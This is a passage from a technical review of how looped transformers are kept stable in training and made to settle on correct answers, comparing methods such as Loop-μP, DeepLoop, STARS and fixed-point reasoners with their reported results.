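The common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and usually multiplies by learned scales. A layer can apply it in several places, and the choice determines whether the state itself can grow. With $f$ for either part of a layer, attention or feedforward, the three main arrangements are

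$$\begin{aligned} \text{pre-norm:} \quad & x \leftarrow x + f(\text{Norm}(x)) \\ \text{post-norm:} \quad & x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + f(x)) \\ \text{sandwich norm:} \quad & x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + f(\text{Norm}(x))) \end{aligned}$$

Pre-norm limits the size of each correction but not the size of their sum. Post-norm and sandwich norm reset the size of the sum after every addition, so the state can't grow from one update to the next. Huginn uses sandwich norm. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that Huginn's hidden states collapsed in its first large training run, and that its developers succeeded only after changing the normalisation and cutting the learning rate to a tenth.

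Normalising the sum also weakens the old state. If the state and the correction have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so normalising it multiplies the old state by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Huginn's recurrent block has four layers with two parts each. If every part behaved this way, one update would keep only $0.71^8$, or about 6%, of the old state directly. Normalisation therefore acts like a carry below 1 whose value the builder doesn't choose.

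Normalising the state also doesn't prevent every failure. In the learning-rate table, a model with a normalised state diverged at a learning rate of 0.0006. Fu and colleagues concluded that normalisation alone is insufficient, because the state still exploded in their plain looped models, which had RMSNorm in every layer. But their code builds on a pre-norm design, which applies RMSNorm to each layer's input. If they kept that arrangement, their result isn't evidence against normalising the sum.

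### Scaling each update

Shrinking the corrections also controls growth, and they need more shrinking when they point the same way. Sixteen corrections of length 1 add up to length 16 if they are aligned, but only about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ if their directions are independent, because then the squares of the lengths add. Separate layers start training with unrelated weights, so their corrections are nearly independent, while a looped block uses the same weights every time and tends to push the state in similar directions.

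Wang and colleagues show the effect in a simple network that multiplies the state by a random matrix $W$, scales the result by $c$ and adds it to the state. After $N$ updates with the same $W$, the state is

$$h_N = (I + cW)^N h_0 = h_0 + N c\, W h_0 + \cdots$$

The second term contains $N$ copies of one vector, so it grows in proportion to $N$. With a different random matrix at each step, the $N$ vectors would point in different directions. For a very wide network whose starting state has norm 1, their formulas give these final norms after 16 steps:

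| Multiplier $c$ | 16 separate layers | One layer repeated 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | about 24,500 |
| 1/√16 = 1/4 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| 1/16 | 1.03 | 1.5 |

A multiplier of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is enough to keep the state at a steady size as $N$ increases when the layers are separate, but a repeated layer needs $1/N$. The numbers in the first row are huge because this network has no normalisation. In a real pre-norm transformer at the start of training, the state's norm grew in proportion to $N$ in the looped model and to $\sqrt{N}$ in the ordinary one.

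The same reasoning applies to the learning rate. Each training step changes the shared weights, and that change acts in all $N$ updates. Its effect on the final state is roughly $N$ times the multiplier times the learning rate, so with a multiplier of $1/N$ the best learning rate should not depend on $N$. A smaller multiplier with a higher learning rate would keep this product the same, but each training step would then change the calculations inside the first update too much. Wang and colleagues prove the rule for linear networks and the simplest form of gradient descent. Extending it to real transformers and to Adam, the usual optimiser, requires further assumptions.

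Their full recipe, Loop-μP, multiplies each correction by $1/N$ for the loop and by a further $1/\sqrt{L}$, up to a constant, for the $L$ distinct layers inside it. They tested it on models of 12, 24 and 48 layers with up to eight updates, each trained on 10 billion tokens. With Loop-μP, the best base learning rate was 0.00125 for every number of updates. Without any scaling, the best rate for the 12-layer model fell from 0.00125 with one or two updates to 0.00075 with eight, and training with four or more updates diverged at rates of 0.003 or more. With a multiplier of $N^{-3/2}$, the best rate instead rose to 0.003. For every number of updates above one, $1/N$ also gave the lowest loss of the four multipliers tested.

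The corrections stayed partly aligned after training. In models with eight updates, every pair among the first seven still pushed the state in positively correlated directions.

The multiplier adds no weights and greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning, because a developer can find the learning rate on a small model with one update and reuse it. Wang and colleagues point out that the Ouro developers had to choose a cautious rate because a search would have taken too much compute. But the developer has to choose $N$ before training. The carry stays at 1, so nothing stops the state from growing if the model runs beyond $N$ updates, and reducing the multiplier at that point would change an update the model has already learned.

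### Limiting the effect of a training step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, use a normalised state and scale it differently:

$$x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(\alpha x + f(\text{Norm}(x))), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2D}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8D}}$$

$D$, which the paper calls $N$, is the total number of layers the model executes, so 12 layers repeated three times give $D = 36$. The factor $\alpha$ enlarges the old state before each addition, so the fraction of it that remains after normalisation moves back towards 1. The factor $\beta$ shrinks the initial weights inside $f$, which can then grow during training.

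Normalisation already fixes the state's size, so the purpose of this rule is to limit how much one training step can change the model's output. Each use of a layer contributes a gradient whose size is proportional to $\beta/\alpha$. When the model next runs, each use passes on the resulting weight change with a strength also proportional to $\beta/\alpha$. A model with separate layers has $2D$ attention and feedforward parts, and each uses only its own weight change, so the total effect is about $2D(\beta/\alpha)^2$. In a loop, a layer used $R$ times collects $R$ gradients into one weight change and then applies that change $R$ times. If all of these contributions are aligned, the total is $R$ times larger:

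$$2DR\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

DeepNorm, an older rule for separate layers, uses $\alpha = (2D)^{1/4}$ and $\beta = (8D)^{-1/4}$. With these values, the effect is a constant 1/2 for separate layers but $R/2$ for an aligned loop. DeepLoop doubles both exponents, which reduces the effect for an aligned loop to $1/(8K)$, where $K$ is the number of distinct layers, so it no longer grows with more updates. For 12 layers repeated three times, this change raises $\alpha$ from 2.9 to 8.5 and lowers $\beta$ from 0.24 to 0.06.

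Loop-μP and DeepLoop both assume that repeated contributions align. Loop-μP adds up the corrections in a forward pass and the effects of one weight change, while DeepLoop also counts the gradients that add up to form that change. The gradient count matters less with Adam, which rescales the gradients so that the learning rate mostly determines how far the weights move. Li and colleagues treat the optimiser's effect as a constant and describe their rule as a cautious choice for the worst case, not as a measurement of how well the contributions align.

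Their experiments support a larger exponent but don't show that 1/2 is safe. In short training runs of a small language model with three hidden-state updates, they tried exponents from 0.30 to 0.60 with five random seeds each. At 0.30, none of the runs learned more than how often each token occurs. Three of the five runs learned more than that at 0.50, and all five did only at 0.55 and above. Among the runs that learned more, larger exponents gave slightly higher losses.

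In longer runs, DeepLoop matched a pre-norm model at one update and beat it at three, five and seven updates. The largest gap was 0.028 in loss, or about 3% in perplexity. Each setting was run only once, and the two models differed in where they normalised as well as how they scaled. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where only the scaling changed, DeepLoop raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles from 36.5% to 39.75% with two guesses per puzzle.

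### Replacing the running sum with attention

The Fully Looped Transformer changes how information travels from one update to the next. Fu and colleagues designed it after plain looped models with six layers failed early in training. With 12 updates, the loss stopped falling within the first 2,000 training steps while the state's norm kept growing. The gradients also varied widely in size from step to step, which the researchers call gradient oscillation. They hypothesize that this happens because the backward pass goes through the same block once per update and adds all the resulting gradients into the same weights, so a slight amplification in the block can have a large effect on the total. They ran no experiment that changes the gradients while leaving the growth of the state alone.

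In their design, each update starts again from the embedded question. The previous update's final state $h_{\text{prev}}$ goes to every layer, but only as the query in attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q = W_Q h_{\text{prev}}, \; K = W_K z, \; V = W_V z)$$

Here $z$ is the layer's current input. The query determines how much weight each text position gets, and the layer averages the value vectors with those weights. A very large $h_{\text{prev}}$ can concentrate the weight on one position, but it can't make the average longer than the longest value vector. The fresh start helps too, because the residual stream never accumulates more than one pass of corrections. Training still collapsed when the researchers instead added $h_{\text{prev}}$ directly to the input of every layer.

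The design needs no extra weights. At the larger size, perplexity fell slightly with more updates, from 40.5 with three to 39.4 with nine. The paper's headline result is a 14.9% improvement in benchmark accuracy over a plain loop with six updates, but that loop was already deteriorating. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with simple input injection, at 42.9% against 42.0% with six updates and 43.4% against 42.7% with nine. At the smaller size, injection did slightly better. Although training was stable, a model trained with nine updates did much worse when it ran 12.

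ARLoop keeps the earlier results separate and averages them directly. Each layer reads

$$h_i = \alpha_{i,0}\, h_0 + \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, b_j$$

where $h_0$ is the embedded question, each $b_j$ is the sum of the corrections from one group of consecutive layer parts, and the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to 1. The layer's input therefore can't be longer than its longest source, however many updates have run. The question is always one of the sources, so the design has input injection built in. Yao and colleagues introduced it to give layers better access to earlier results, so the bound is a side benefit.

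A layer doesn't need the whole history, so ARLoop normally keeps only the question and the three most recent groups. In a model with four updates, one of the last layer parts placed 96% of its weight on these. With this shorter history, training processes about 10% fewer tokens per second than with pre-norm, compared with 15% fewer for the full history, and memory use is almost the same.

### A gate that starts nearly closed

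Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, controls each update with a learned gate, as older recurrent networks did. The block computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$, and the gate $z_t$ mixes it with the old one:

$$h_t = z_t\, \tilde h_t + (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1}, \qquad z_t = \sigma\big([\tilde h_t ; h_{t-1}]\,W_z - 2\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Because $\sigma(-2)$ is about 0.12, the gate initially takes 12% of the candidate and keeps 88% of the old state. Chen argues that keeping most of the old state preserves gradients. Over 16 updates, the path that bypasses the block keeps $0.88^{16}$, or about 13%, of the gradient. A gate starting halfway open would keep $0.5^{16}$, or about 0.0015%.

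This calculation overstates the gate's importance, because the block has a bypass of its own. In the pre-norm version that Chen writes out, the candidate is the old state plus the layers' corrections and a learned signal for the update number. If $g_t$ is the sum of those additions, then

$$h_t = z_t\,(h_{t-1} + g_t) + (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} = h_{t-1} + z_t\, g_t$$

The old state carries over in full whatever the gate's value, and gradients keep their direct path through it. The gate scales only the corrections added to it, much as Loop-μP's multiplier does, but it learns a separate factor for each number in the state. On two of the three tasks, the corrections also pass through LayerScale, which applies learned multipliers that start at 0.0001.

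The results fit this reading. On questions harder than those in training, removing both the gate and LayerScale slightly raised accuracy on nested true-or-false expressions (from 95% to 97%) and on family relations (from 60% to 62%). The gate helped on the third task, which asks whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Accuracy there ranged from 62% to 76% across random seeds without the gate, while models with it averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. All of these models have recurrent blocks with fewer than a million weights, so it isn't clear whether a large language model would benefit from the gate.

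### Combining the choices

Parcae combines a limited carry, input injection, a normalised prelude output $e$ and pre-norm layers. These work together because each handles a different source of hidden-state growth. Normalising $e$ is the easiest to add to another design, since any loop that injects the question can receive an $e$ that is too large.

Combining a limited carry with Loop-μP's multiplier needs more care. The $1/N$ rule assumes a carry of 1, so that aligned corrections keep adding up. With a carry of $a$, $N$ aligned corrections of length 1 add up to

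$$\frac{1 - a^N}{1 - a}$$

For a carry of 0.9, this is 8.1 after 16 updates and never exceeds 10. Dividing by $N$ as well would make the corrections smaller than necessary, and more so as $N$ grows. Neither paper tests the combination. DeepLoop's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on normalising the state, so they don't transfer directly to a pre-norm model. The Fully Looped Transformer and ARLoop replace the sum that the carry and the multiplier control, which makes both less relevant.

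The papers disagree most about whether the state itself needs normalising. Huginn's developers found this necessary, and DeepLoop builds on normalisation. Prairie and colleagues call it unnecessary once the carry is below 1. Only Yao and colleagues compared these designs directly. They trained each with a fixed number of updates, tuned the learning rates and kept the other training settings the same. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

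| Design | 140M, 1 update | 140M, 3 updates | 140M, 5 updates | 370M, 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich norm | 18.98 | 17.19 | 16.59 | 12.97 |
| DeepLoop | 18.72 | 17.05 | 16.52 | 12.78 |
| Plain pre-norm | 18.37 | 16.91 | 16.34 | 12.48 |
| Parcae with injection | 18.37 | 16.55 | 15.96 | 12.30 |

Plain pre-norm beats both designs that normalise the state, even with a single update, so looping doesn't explain all of their disadvantage. This contradicts the results of Li and colleagues, whose DeepLoop models beat pre-norm. Unlike this comparison, theirs used the same optimiser settings for both designs. It also used more training text. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

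The number of updates and the learning rate explain much of the remaining disagreement. Yao and colleagues ran at most five updates. Li and colleagues' pre-norm model still trained with seven, and Wang and colleagues' unscaled one with eight, but only at a reduced learning rate. Fu and colleagues' plain loop collapsed at nine, and Prairie and colleagues' unconstrained model diverged at an average of eight. With a few updates and a well-chosen learning rate, a pre-norm model may need no extra protection. With more updates or a higher rate, something has to limit the state's growth, and in these small models a carry below 1 did this with lower perplexity than normalising the state. There is less evidence at larger scales. Huginn and the larger Ouro both normalise the state, and the largest Parcae has only 1.3 billion weights.

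## Training the updates to settle on a correct answer

A bounded state can still settle on a wrong answer, or reach the right one and then leave it. If a model always trains with eight updates, its loss depends only on the answer after the eighth, so training doesn't penalize losing that answer at the ninth. Training can correct this by applying the loss to more of the states along the way or adding a penalty that draws nearby states together.

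### One training step

Looped models that train with a varying number of updates mostly follow the same procedure. For each batch of examples, the training program:

1. draws a number of updates $T$ from a distribution with a chosen mean;
2. runs the first $T-K$ updates without storing intermediate results;
3. runs the last $K$ updates and stores what the backward pass needs;
4. decodes the final state, computes the loss, and works backwards through those $K$ updates to change the weights.

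Puzzle models are usually trained by repeating this several times on the same puzzle, each time continuing from the previous final state with the changed weights. The program first detaches that state, so the next backward pass doesn't trace the updates that produced it.

Engineers call the shortened backward pass truncated backpropagation. It saves memory and avoids long products of Jacobians. If $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the update from $h_s$ to $h_{s+1}$, the full gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

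$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_T}\, J_{T-1} J_{T-2} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\Big|_{h_t}$$

An early update affects the loss through many Jacobians. If each one multiplies by 0.9, 64 of them shrink that update's contribution to about 0.1% of its original size. If each multiplies by 1.1, they enlarge it by a factor of 446.

Truncation keeps only the last $K$ terms of the sum. Near a fixed point where every Jacobian multiplies by $a$, those terms make up a fraction $1-a^K$ of the full gradient when the run is very long. With $K=4$, this is 94% for $a=0.5$ but only 34% for $a=0.9$, so the truncated gradient is much more accurate when the state settles quickly.

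### How far back the gradient should reach

Prairie and colleagues tested different values of $K$ on small language models. With $K$ fixed at four, perplexity fell from 11.91 with a mean of four updates to 11.62 with eight, but was 11.69 with 32, despite far more computation. With the mean fixed at 20, raising $K$ from four to 12 lowered perplexity from 12.09 to 11.86. Extra updates therefore seem to help only if the gradient reaches enough of them. Parcae sets $K$ to half the mean number of updates.

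Parcae also corrects how the program draws $T$. Huginn's procedure drew the number of unstored updates and then always added $K$ more, so the model never trained with fewer than $K$. Parcae draws the total first and then decides how many updates to store. In a test where the mean and $K$ were both eight, the old procedure always gave eight updates. The two procedures led to almost the same loss at eight updates, but the corrected one led to lower loss at four, 16 and 64.

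### A separate depth for each sequence

Huginn's training drew one depth for each micro-batch, the group of sequences that a processor handles together. Training is meant to minimise the average loss over all depths, and a single depth gives a noisy estimate of that average. Parcae instead draws a separate depth for each sequence.

Training would be slow if sequences finished at different times, so those with fewer updates start later. If three sequences draw 3, 8 and 11 updates, the first waits eight rounds, the second waits three, and the third starts immediately. All three finish together, so one backward pass covers the last $K$ rounds for the whole group. Prairie and colleagues measured only a 1.8% increase in training time.

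The table gives perplexity on held-out text for the two methods.

| Weights | One depth for each | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | micro-batch | 36.75 | 16.65 | 13.81 |
| | sequence | 17.15 | 14.08 | 13.59 |
| 350 million | micro-batch | 12.80 | 10.40 | 10.24 |
| | sequence | 10.49 | 10.09 | 10.11 |

Most of the benefit comes when the model runs few updates. With one update, the larger model's perplexity fell from 167.61 to 17.92. In a separate test on a 140-million-weight model with a constrained carry, the loss after one update fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight barely changed. The spikes in the training loss, which had coincided with very large final steps, also disappeared, so sampling by sequence may have helped the state settle.

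These tests compare two ways of varying the depth during training. The ARLoop results suggest that a builder who will always run the same number of updates may still prefer to train with a fixed depth.

### Losses along the way

Huang and colleagues turned an ordinary stack of layers into a strong Sudoku solver one change at a time. Each iteration applies a two-layer block 21 times, and training runs up to 16 iterations. The percentages are the share of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved completely.

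| Training method | Solved |
|---|---|
| 42 separate layers | 2.6% |
| One iteration of a shared block | 32.6% |
| Two iterations, full gradient, loss at the end | 51.3% |
| 16 iterations, detached between iterations, loss at the end | 51.8% |
| The same, with a loss after every iteration and one weight change at the end | 47.1% |
| The same, with losses only from the 12th iteration on | 57.5% |
| A loss and a weight change after every iteration | 74.7% |
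| The same, with a second, slower state | 76.5% |
| The same, with learned halting during training | 84.8% |

Training with a full gradient through sixteen iterations ran out of memory. Detaching the gradient made the run possible, but with a single loss at the end, sixteen iterations were hardly better than two. Adding a loss after every iteration made the results worse because it pushed early, half-finished states towards the final answer. The updates shrank sharply at first and then levelled off in size, so it was better to apply a loss to the later states.

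The largest improvement came from updating the weights after every iteration, which Huang and colleagues call segmented online training. The losses are in the same places as in the 47.1% run, but each iteration starts from the carried state and uses the latest weights. Updating the weights only at the end would rely on corrections computed for a sequence of states that the updated model may no longer produce.

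This only works if the state can keep up with the changing weights. Suppose each iteration multiplies the distance to the current fixed point by at most $\rho$, and each weight change moves that fixed point by at most $\delta$. The distance $e_s$ after iteration $s$ then satisfies

$$e_{s+1} \le \rho\, e_s + \delta$$

so it eventually falls to at most about $\delta/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$ this is twice the movement of the fixed point, and with $\rho = 0.9$ it is ten times. Fast settling and small weight changes both keep the carried state useful.

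The effects in the last two rows depend on the other training choices. In a more detailed ablation, adding the slower state lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.8% when the gradient covered a whole iteration, but raised it from 67.2% to 75.4% when the gradient covered only a third. Learned halting removes a puzzle from the batch once a predicted score indicates that the answer is right, which leaves more of the training for hard puzzles. With learned halting, accuracy on the training puzzles fell from 99.3% to 82.2%, while accuracy on new ones rose. When the program instead halted once the answer matched the true one, accuracy fell to 13.6%, because the model overfitted and came to use little more than one iteration.

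### Four-digit addition with 12 arrangements of normalisation

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a single looped transformer layer on 100,000 four-digit additions with four updates, then ran it for more updates to see how it behaved beyond its trained depth. They tried three normalisers (LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version without learned scales) in four positions.

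The choice of normaliser hardly mattered, but the position did. In two of the positions, the running sum itself stays unnormalised. These models kept their accuracy for a while beyond four updates, but the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. In the other two positions, the layer normalises the sum. These states stayed bounded and settled, but on poor answers, and accuracy held for only a few extra updates. (The paper's introduction describes the growth as exponential. Its own explanation, that the layer keeps adding corrections of limited size, implies linear growth.)

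Adding layers before and after the loop made almost no difference. Varying the number of updates during training helped the unnormalised models stay accurate at depths far beyond those they had trained on, although their states still drifted. But it made training less reliable for the models that normalise the sum, and some of them never learned to add.

The third remedy was an L2 penalty on $\|h_{t+1}-h_t\|$, the size of each step. It barely helped the unnormalised models and had no effect on the others, and combining it with varied depth worked less well than varied depth alone. One reason may be that the step can be small at an unstable fixed point even though neighbouring states move away from it.

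### Penalising the Jacobian

STARS, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, penalises the update's sensitivity to small changes. For each training example it runs a random number of updates $t$, picks a random direction $v$ of length 1, and measures how much one more update would stretch it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STARS}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\|J(h_t)\,v\|^2$$

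Automatic differentiation can compute $Jv$ without building the full matrix $J$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the factor $1-\lambda$, which makes little difference at that value.)

On addition, a model that normalises the sum and trains with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy for every number of updates tested, and its state settled quickly. With $\lambda$ set to 0.15 or 0.20, the model struggled to learn addition.

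Ouro 1.4B, whose accuracy falls beyond four updates, was the harder test. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 400,000 mathematics problems, sampling the number of updates from one to 16. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 updates | 4 updates | 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.52 | 67.41 | 55.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.25 | 70.46 | 52.97 |
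| STARS | 66.90 | 74.18 | 65.55 |

STARS roughly halves the drop in score between four updates and eight, to 8.6 points from 17.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. It also improves the best score, but eight updates still do slightly worse than two. One of the five benchmarks, AMC23, appears to have only about 40 problems, because its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. Without AMC23, the drop is 6.4 points with STARS and 15.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, so the advantage doesn't depend on that small test.

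Varied depth and the Jacobian penalty each slowed the decline when used alone, and together they generally slowed it most. The full method took about twice the training effort of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, while either part alone took about 1.5 times.

### What one random direction measures

Yang and colleagues describe their penalty as an estimate of the squared spectral radius, obtained from one step of power iteration. One step isn't enough for that. In $D$ dimensions, the coordinates of a random unit vector are uncorrelated and have a mean square of $1/D$, so the average penalty is

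$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{D}$$

The sum of squared entries, $\|J\|_F^2$, is the squared Frobenius norm. This average can be far above or far below the squared spectral radius.

The penalty can overestimate or underestimate the spectral radius. The matrix that Buehlmaier used to show temporary growth, with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and a 5 above it, has a spectral radius of 0.9. Its squared entries add up to 26.62, so the average penalty is 13.31, which corresponds to a radius of 3.65. A diagonal matrix with 1,000 diagonal entries, one of them 1.5 and the rest 0.1, has a radius of 1.5, but the penalty corresponds to 0.11 because a random direction barely overlaps with the one unstable direction.

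The paper's equation, unlike its pseudocode, can be read as applying $J$ once to choose the direction and again to measure the stretch. That doesn't solve the problem, because in Buehlmaier's example, starting from (0, 1), the second multiplication still stretches the vector by a factor of 1.78. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) use up to 20 steps but warn that the result still doesn't certify the radius when the Jacobian is non-normal, so they check individual cases with a more accurate eigenvalue method.

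STARS also measures the Jacobian at the state the model has reached, which may not be near a fixed point. Its results are good evidence that making the update less sensitive at many depths helps, but they don't show that the benefit comes from controlling the spectral radius.

### The same penalty in deep equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for the fixed point $z^*$, have a particular need for small Jacobians. A change in the weights moves the fixed point by

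$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

When the hidden state is a single number, the first factor is $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the multiplier. This factor is 2 for $a = 0.5$ and 100 for $a = 0.99$. When $a$ is close to 1, a small weight change can move the fixed point a long way, and any error in locating the fixed point can distort the gradient. Daulbaev and colleagues point out that truncated backpropagation through $K$ updates near a fixed point approximates the same formula, because it keeps the first $K$ terms of $(I-J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \cdots$.

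Bai, Koltun and Kolter addressed the problem in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021). Yang and colleagues say that line of work penalised the Frobenius norm, which they consider too restrictive because a matrix can have a large Frobenius norm but a small spectral radius. But on average their own penalty equals the squared Frobenius norm divided by $D$, so STARS is closer to the older method than its description suggests. Its main addition is to apply the penalty at randomly drawn depths in a language model.

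### Four kinds of attractor landscape

A Jacobian penalty encourages the state to settle but doesn't affect which answer it settles on. Huang and colleagues approach training as a question of where the attractors are. An attractor is a fixed point or a small orbit that draws in nearby states, and its basin is the set of starting states that end up there. They ran Sudoku puzzles from hundreds of random starting states and distinguished four cases:

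| Attractors the model can reach | Effect of more updates | Effect of more restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None gives the right answer | None | None |
| Right and wrong ones compete | Useful only inside a right basin | Very useful |
| A right one with a small or weak basin | Useful once the state is inside | Useful for finding it |
| A right one with a broad, stable basin | Reliably useful | Little more to gain |

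Two changes to training aim to produce the last case. One starts each run from random noise instead of the same fixed state, so the loss applies to runs from many parts of the state space. The other makes each update slightly incomplete and adds a little noise:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.95\,\big(f(z_k; x) - z_k\big) + 0.01\,\varepsilon_k$$

where $x$ is the puzzle and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with variance 1. The noise can knock the state out of a weak wrong basin before it settles there. Without changing the number of test iterations, the two methods had these effects:

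| Training | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random start | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random start and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |

The changes raised the average Sudoku score across five training runs from 84.3% to 86.2%, a small but repeatable gain. A learned starting state did no better than a fixed one.

### Path independence

Random starts also encourage path independence, meaning that the updates lead to the same fixed point wherever they begin. Anil, Pokle and colleagues introduced the idea in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). A single fixed point gives extra updates a definite target. Huginn starts from a random state for the same reason.

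For each puzzle, Huang and colleagues compare the accuracy of one run with the average over 128 runs from different starts. On mazes, the mean difference fell from 28.6 points with the original training to 3.7 with random starts and 1.3 with noise as well. On Sudoku, it fell from 3.6 points to about 0.1. A small difference shows that the runs have similar accuracy, but not that their states are the same or their answers are correct, since a model that always failed would have a difference of zero.

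### More updates or more restarts

Training uses at most 16 iterations, but the trained model improves when it runs for more. Huang and colleagues also restart it from different random states and keep the run whose state changed least over the last three iterations. This selection method needs no separate program to check the answers.

| Iterations per run | Restarts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
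|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Restarts helped only after about four iterations, when the runs had begun to approach their attractors. The best way to choose among the runs depends on how the model was trained. In the original Tiny Recursive Model, choosing the run that settled best could be less reliable than taking a majority vote, because wrong answers could settle just as well as correct ones. After training with random starts and noise, choosing the best-settled run gave higher accuracy than voting and needed fewer restarts.

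The result in the last row takes a great deal of computation, at 8,192 iterations per puzzle, or about 344,000 layer applications. The paper's abstract links "over 99%" accuracy to unrolling up to 40,000 layers, but that depth corresponds to a single run of 1,024 iterations, which solved 96.1% of Sudoku-Lite, a random sample of 2,048 puzzles from the full test. Runs of 256 and 64 iterations solved 94.6% and 90.9%.

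The Sudoku-Lite result also gives some reason to doubt the headline figure of 99.8%. With 64 iterations and 128 restarts, the model solved 97.9% of that sample, failing on about 43 puzzles. At 99.8%, it would have failed on about four. Random sampling can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the two results may come from different rules for combining restarts.

The maze result comes from a small model, with one layer and 128 numbers per position, chosen because larger models came close to a perfect score. It also needed a new dataset, because the original mazes often have several shortest paths but the training data marks only one as correct. The loss therefore penalises a state for settling on another valid path. Models trained on the original mazes didn't improve with more iterations and sometimes got slightly worse. When a task has several right answers, the training loss must accept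 all of them, or the extra updates may have no consistent target.

### Building settling into the update

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, designed a puzzle model that runs until its state stops changing. It uses pre-norm layers but limits the carry in two places. Each attention or feedforward part computes

$$x \leftarrow \alpha_1 x + \beta_1 f(\text{Norm}(x))$$

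and between updates the model mixes in the encoded puzzle $e$:

$$h \leftarrow \alpha_2 h + \beta_2 e$$

Both $\alpha$ values are below 1. With $2L$ parts in the loop, a full update keeps $\alpha_2\alpha_1^{2L}$ of the old state directly, and $\beta_2$ supplies the rest from the puzzle, which keeps the state bounded. If the layers enlarge the distance between two states by at most a factor $m$, and $\alpha_2 m$ is below 1, then every starting state leads to the same fixed point. Training doesn't enforce $\alpha_2 m < 1$, and the model sometimes orbits instead of settling.

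Damping can stop some of these orbits. The model moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the proposed new state, which leaves the fixed points where they were but changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Jacobian to

$$1 - \eta + \eta\lambda$$

An eigenvalue of −1.2 makes the state oscillate with growing swings. Damping with $\eta = 0.5$ changes the eigenvalue to −0.1, and the swings die out. An eigenvalue of 1.1 stays above 1 for every positive $\eta$, so damping can't stabilize it. The model starts with little damping and increases it whenever the residual stops improving.

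During training, the program applies the loss after every few updates and detaches the state each time. It stops updating when the residual is small enough or damping has made the steps very short. With 7 million weights and no second, slower state, the model solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in a single run, compared with a published 74.7% for the Tiny Recursive Model and 93.0% for Huang and colleagues' model in one run of 64 iterations. On the five-object shuffle task, after training on at most 32 shuffles, it got 98.8% right at 128 shuffles, compared with 39.4% for the Tiny Recursive Model. Adding a short convolution, which suits this task, raised the Tiny Recursive Model to 97.2%, so settling isn't the only way to handle longer inputs.

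Daulbaev and colleagues, who propose a rival method, then tested whether the published Sudoku model settles. It solved 89% of 1,000 puzzles, but the relative residual when it stopped was never below 0.001, and its median was 0.031. The stopping threshold is 0.1, so the model can stop while its state is still changing. In one solved puzzle, the leading eigenvalues were about $-0.13 \pm 1.03i$, with absolute value 1.04. Damping with $\eta$ below 0.966 would have stabilised the updates, but $\eta$ was still about 0.99 when the model stopped. The answers were usually right even though the states weren't fixed points, so the benefits of this training don't depend on settling completely.

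### When the state is itself the answer

The rival model from Daulbaev and colleagues updates its answer directly. For each Sudoku cell, it holds a probability for every digit, along with a few extra numbers for intermediate work, and the most probable digits form its current answer. All these probabilities lie in a bounded, closed and convex set, and every update keeps them inside it. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map of such a set to itself has a fixed point, so this model has at least one whatever its weights are. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the updates will reach a fixed point or that the answer there will be correct.

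Training has to make the updates both settle and reach the correct answer. For Sudoku, the program draws the number of updates at random, with a mean of about 32 and occasional much larger values, so a model that finds the answer at one depth and then loses it does badly at others. A quarter of the runs start from random probabilities, and a small penalty on the residual discourages further movement. The model solved 95.1% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in single runs of up to 35,000 updates, though it settled on wrong grids for a few puzzles.

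Similar training left a 201-million-parameter language model unable to give useful answers after its early updates. During training, gradients from the loss reached only the updates after the first 16. The model scored 32.0% on ARC-Easy after one update, 28.4% after eight, 49.5% after 16 and 51.9% after 24. Stopping early would therefore save computation but lose nearly all the gain in accuracy.

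### What a small residual does not guarantee

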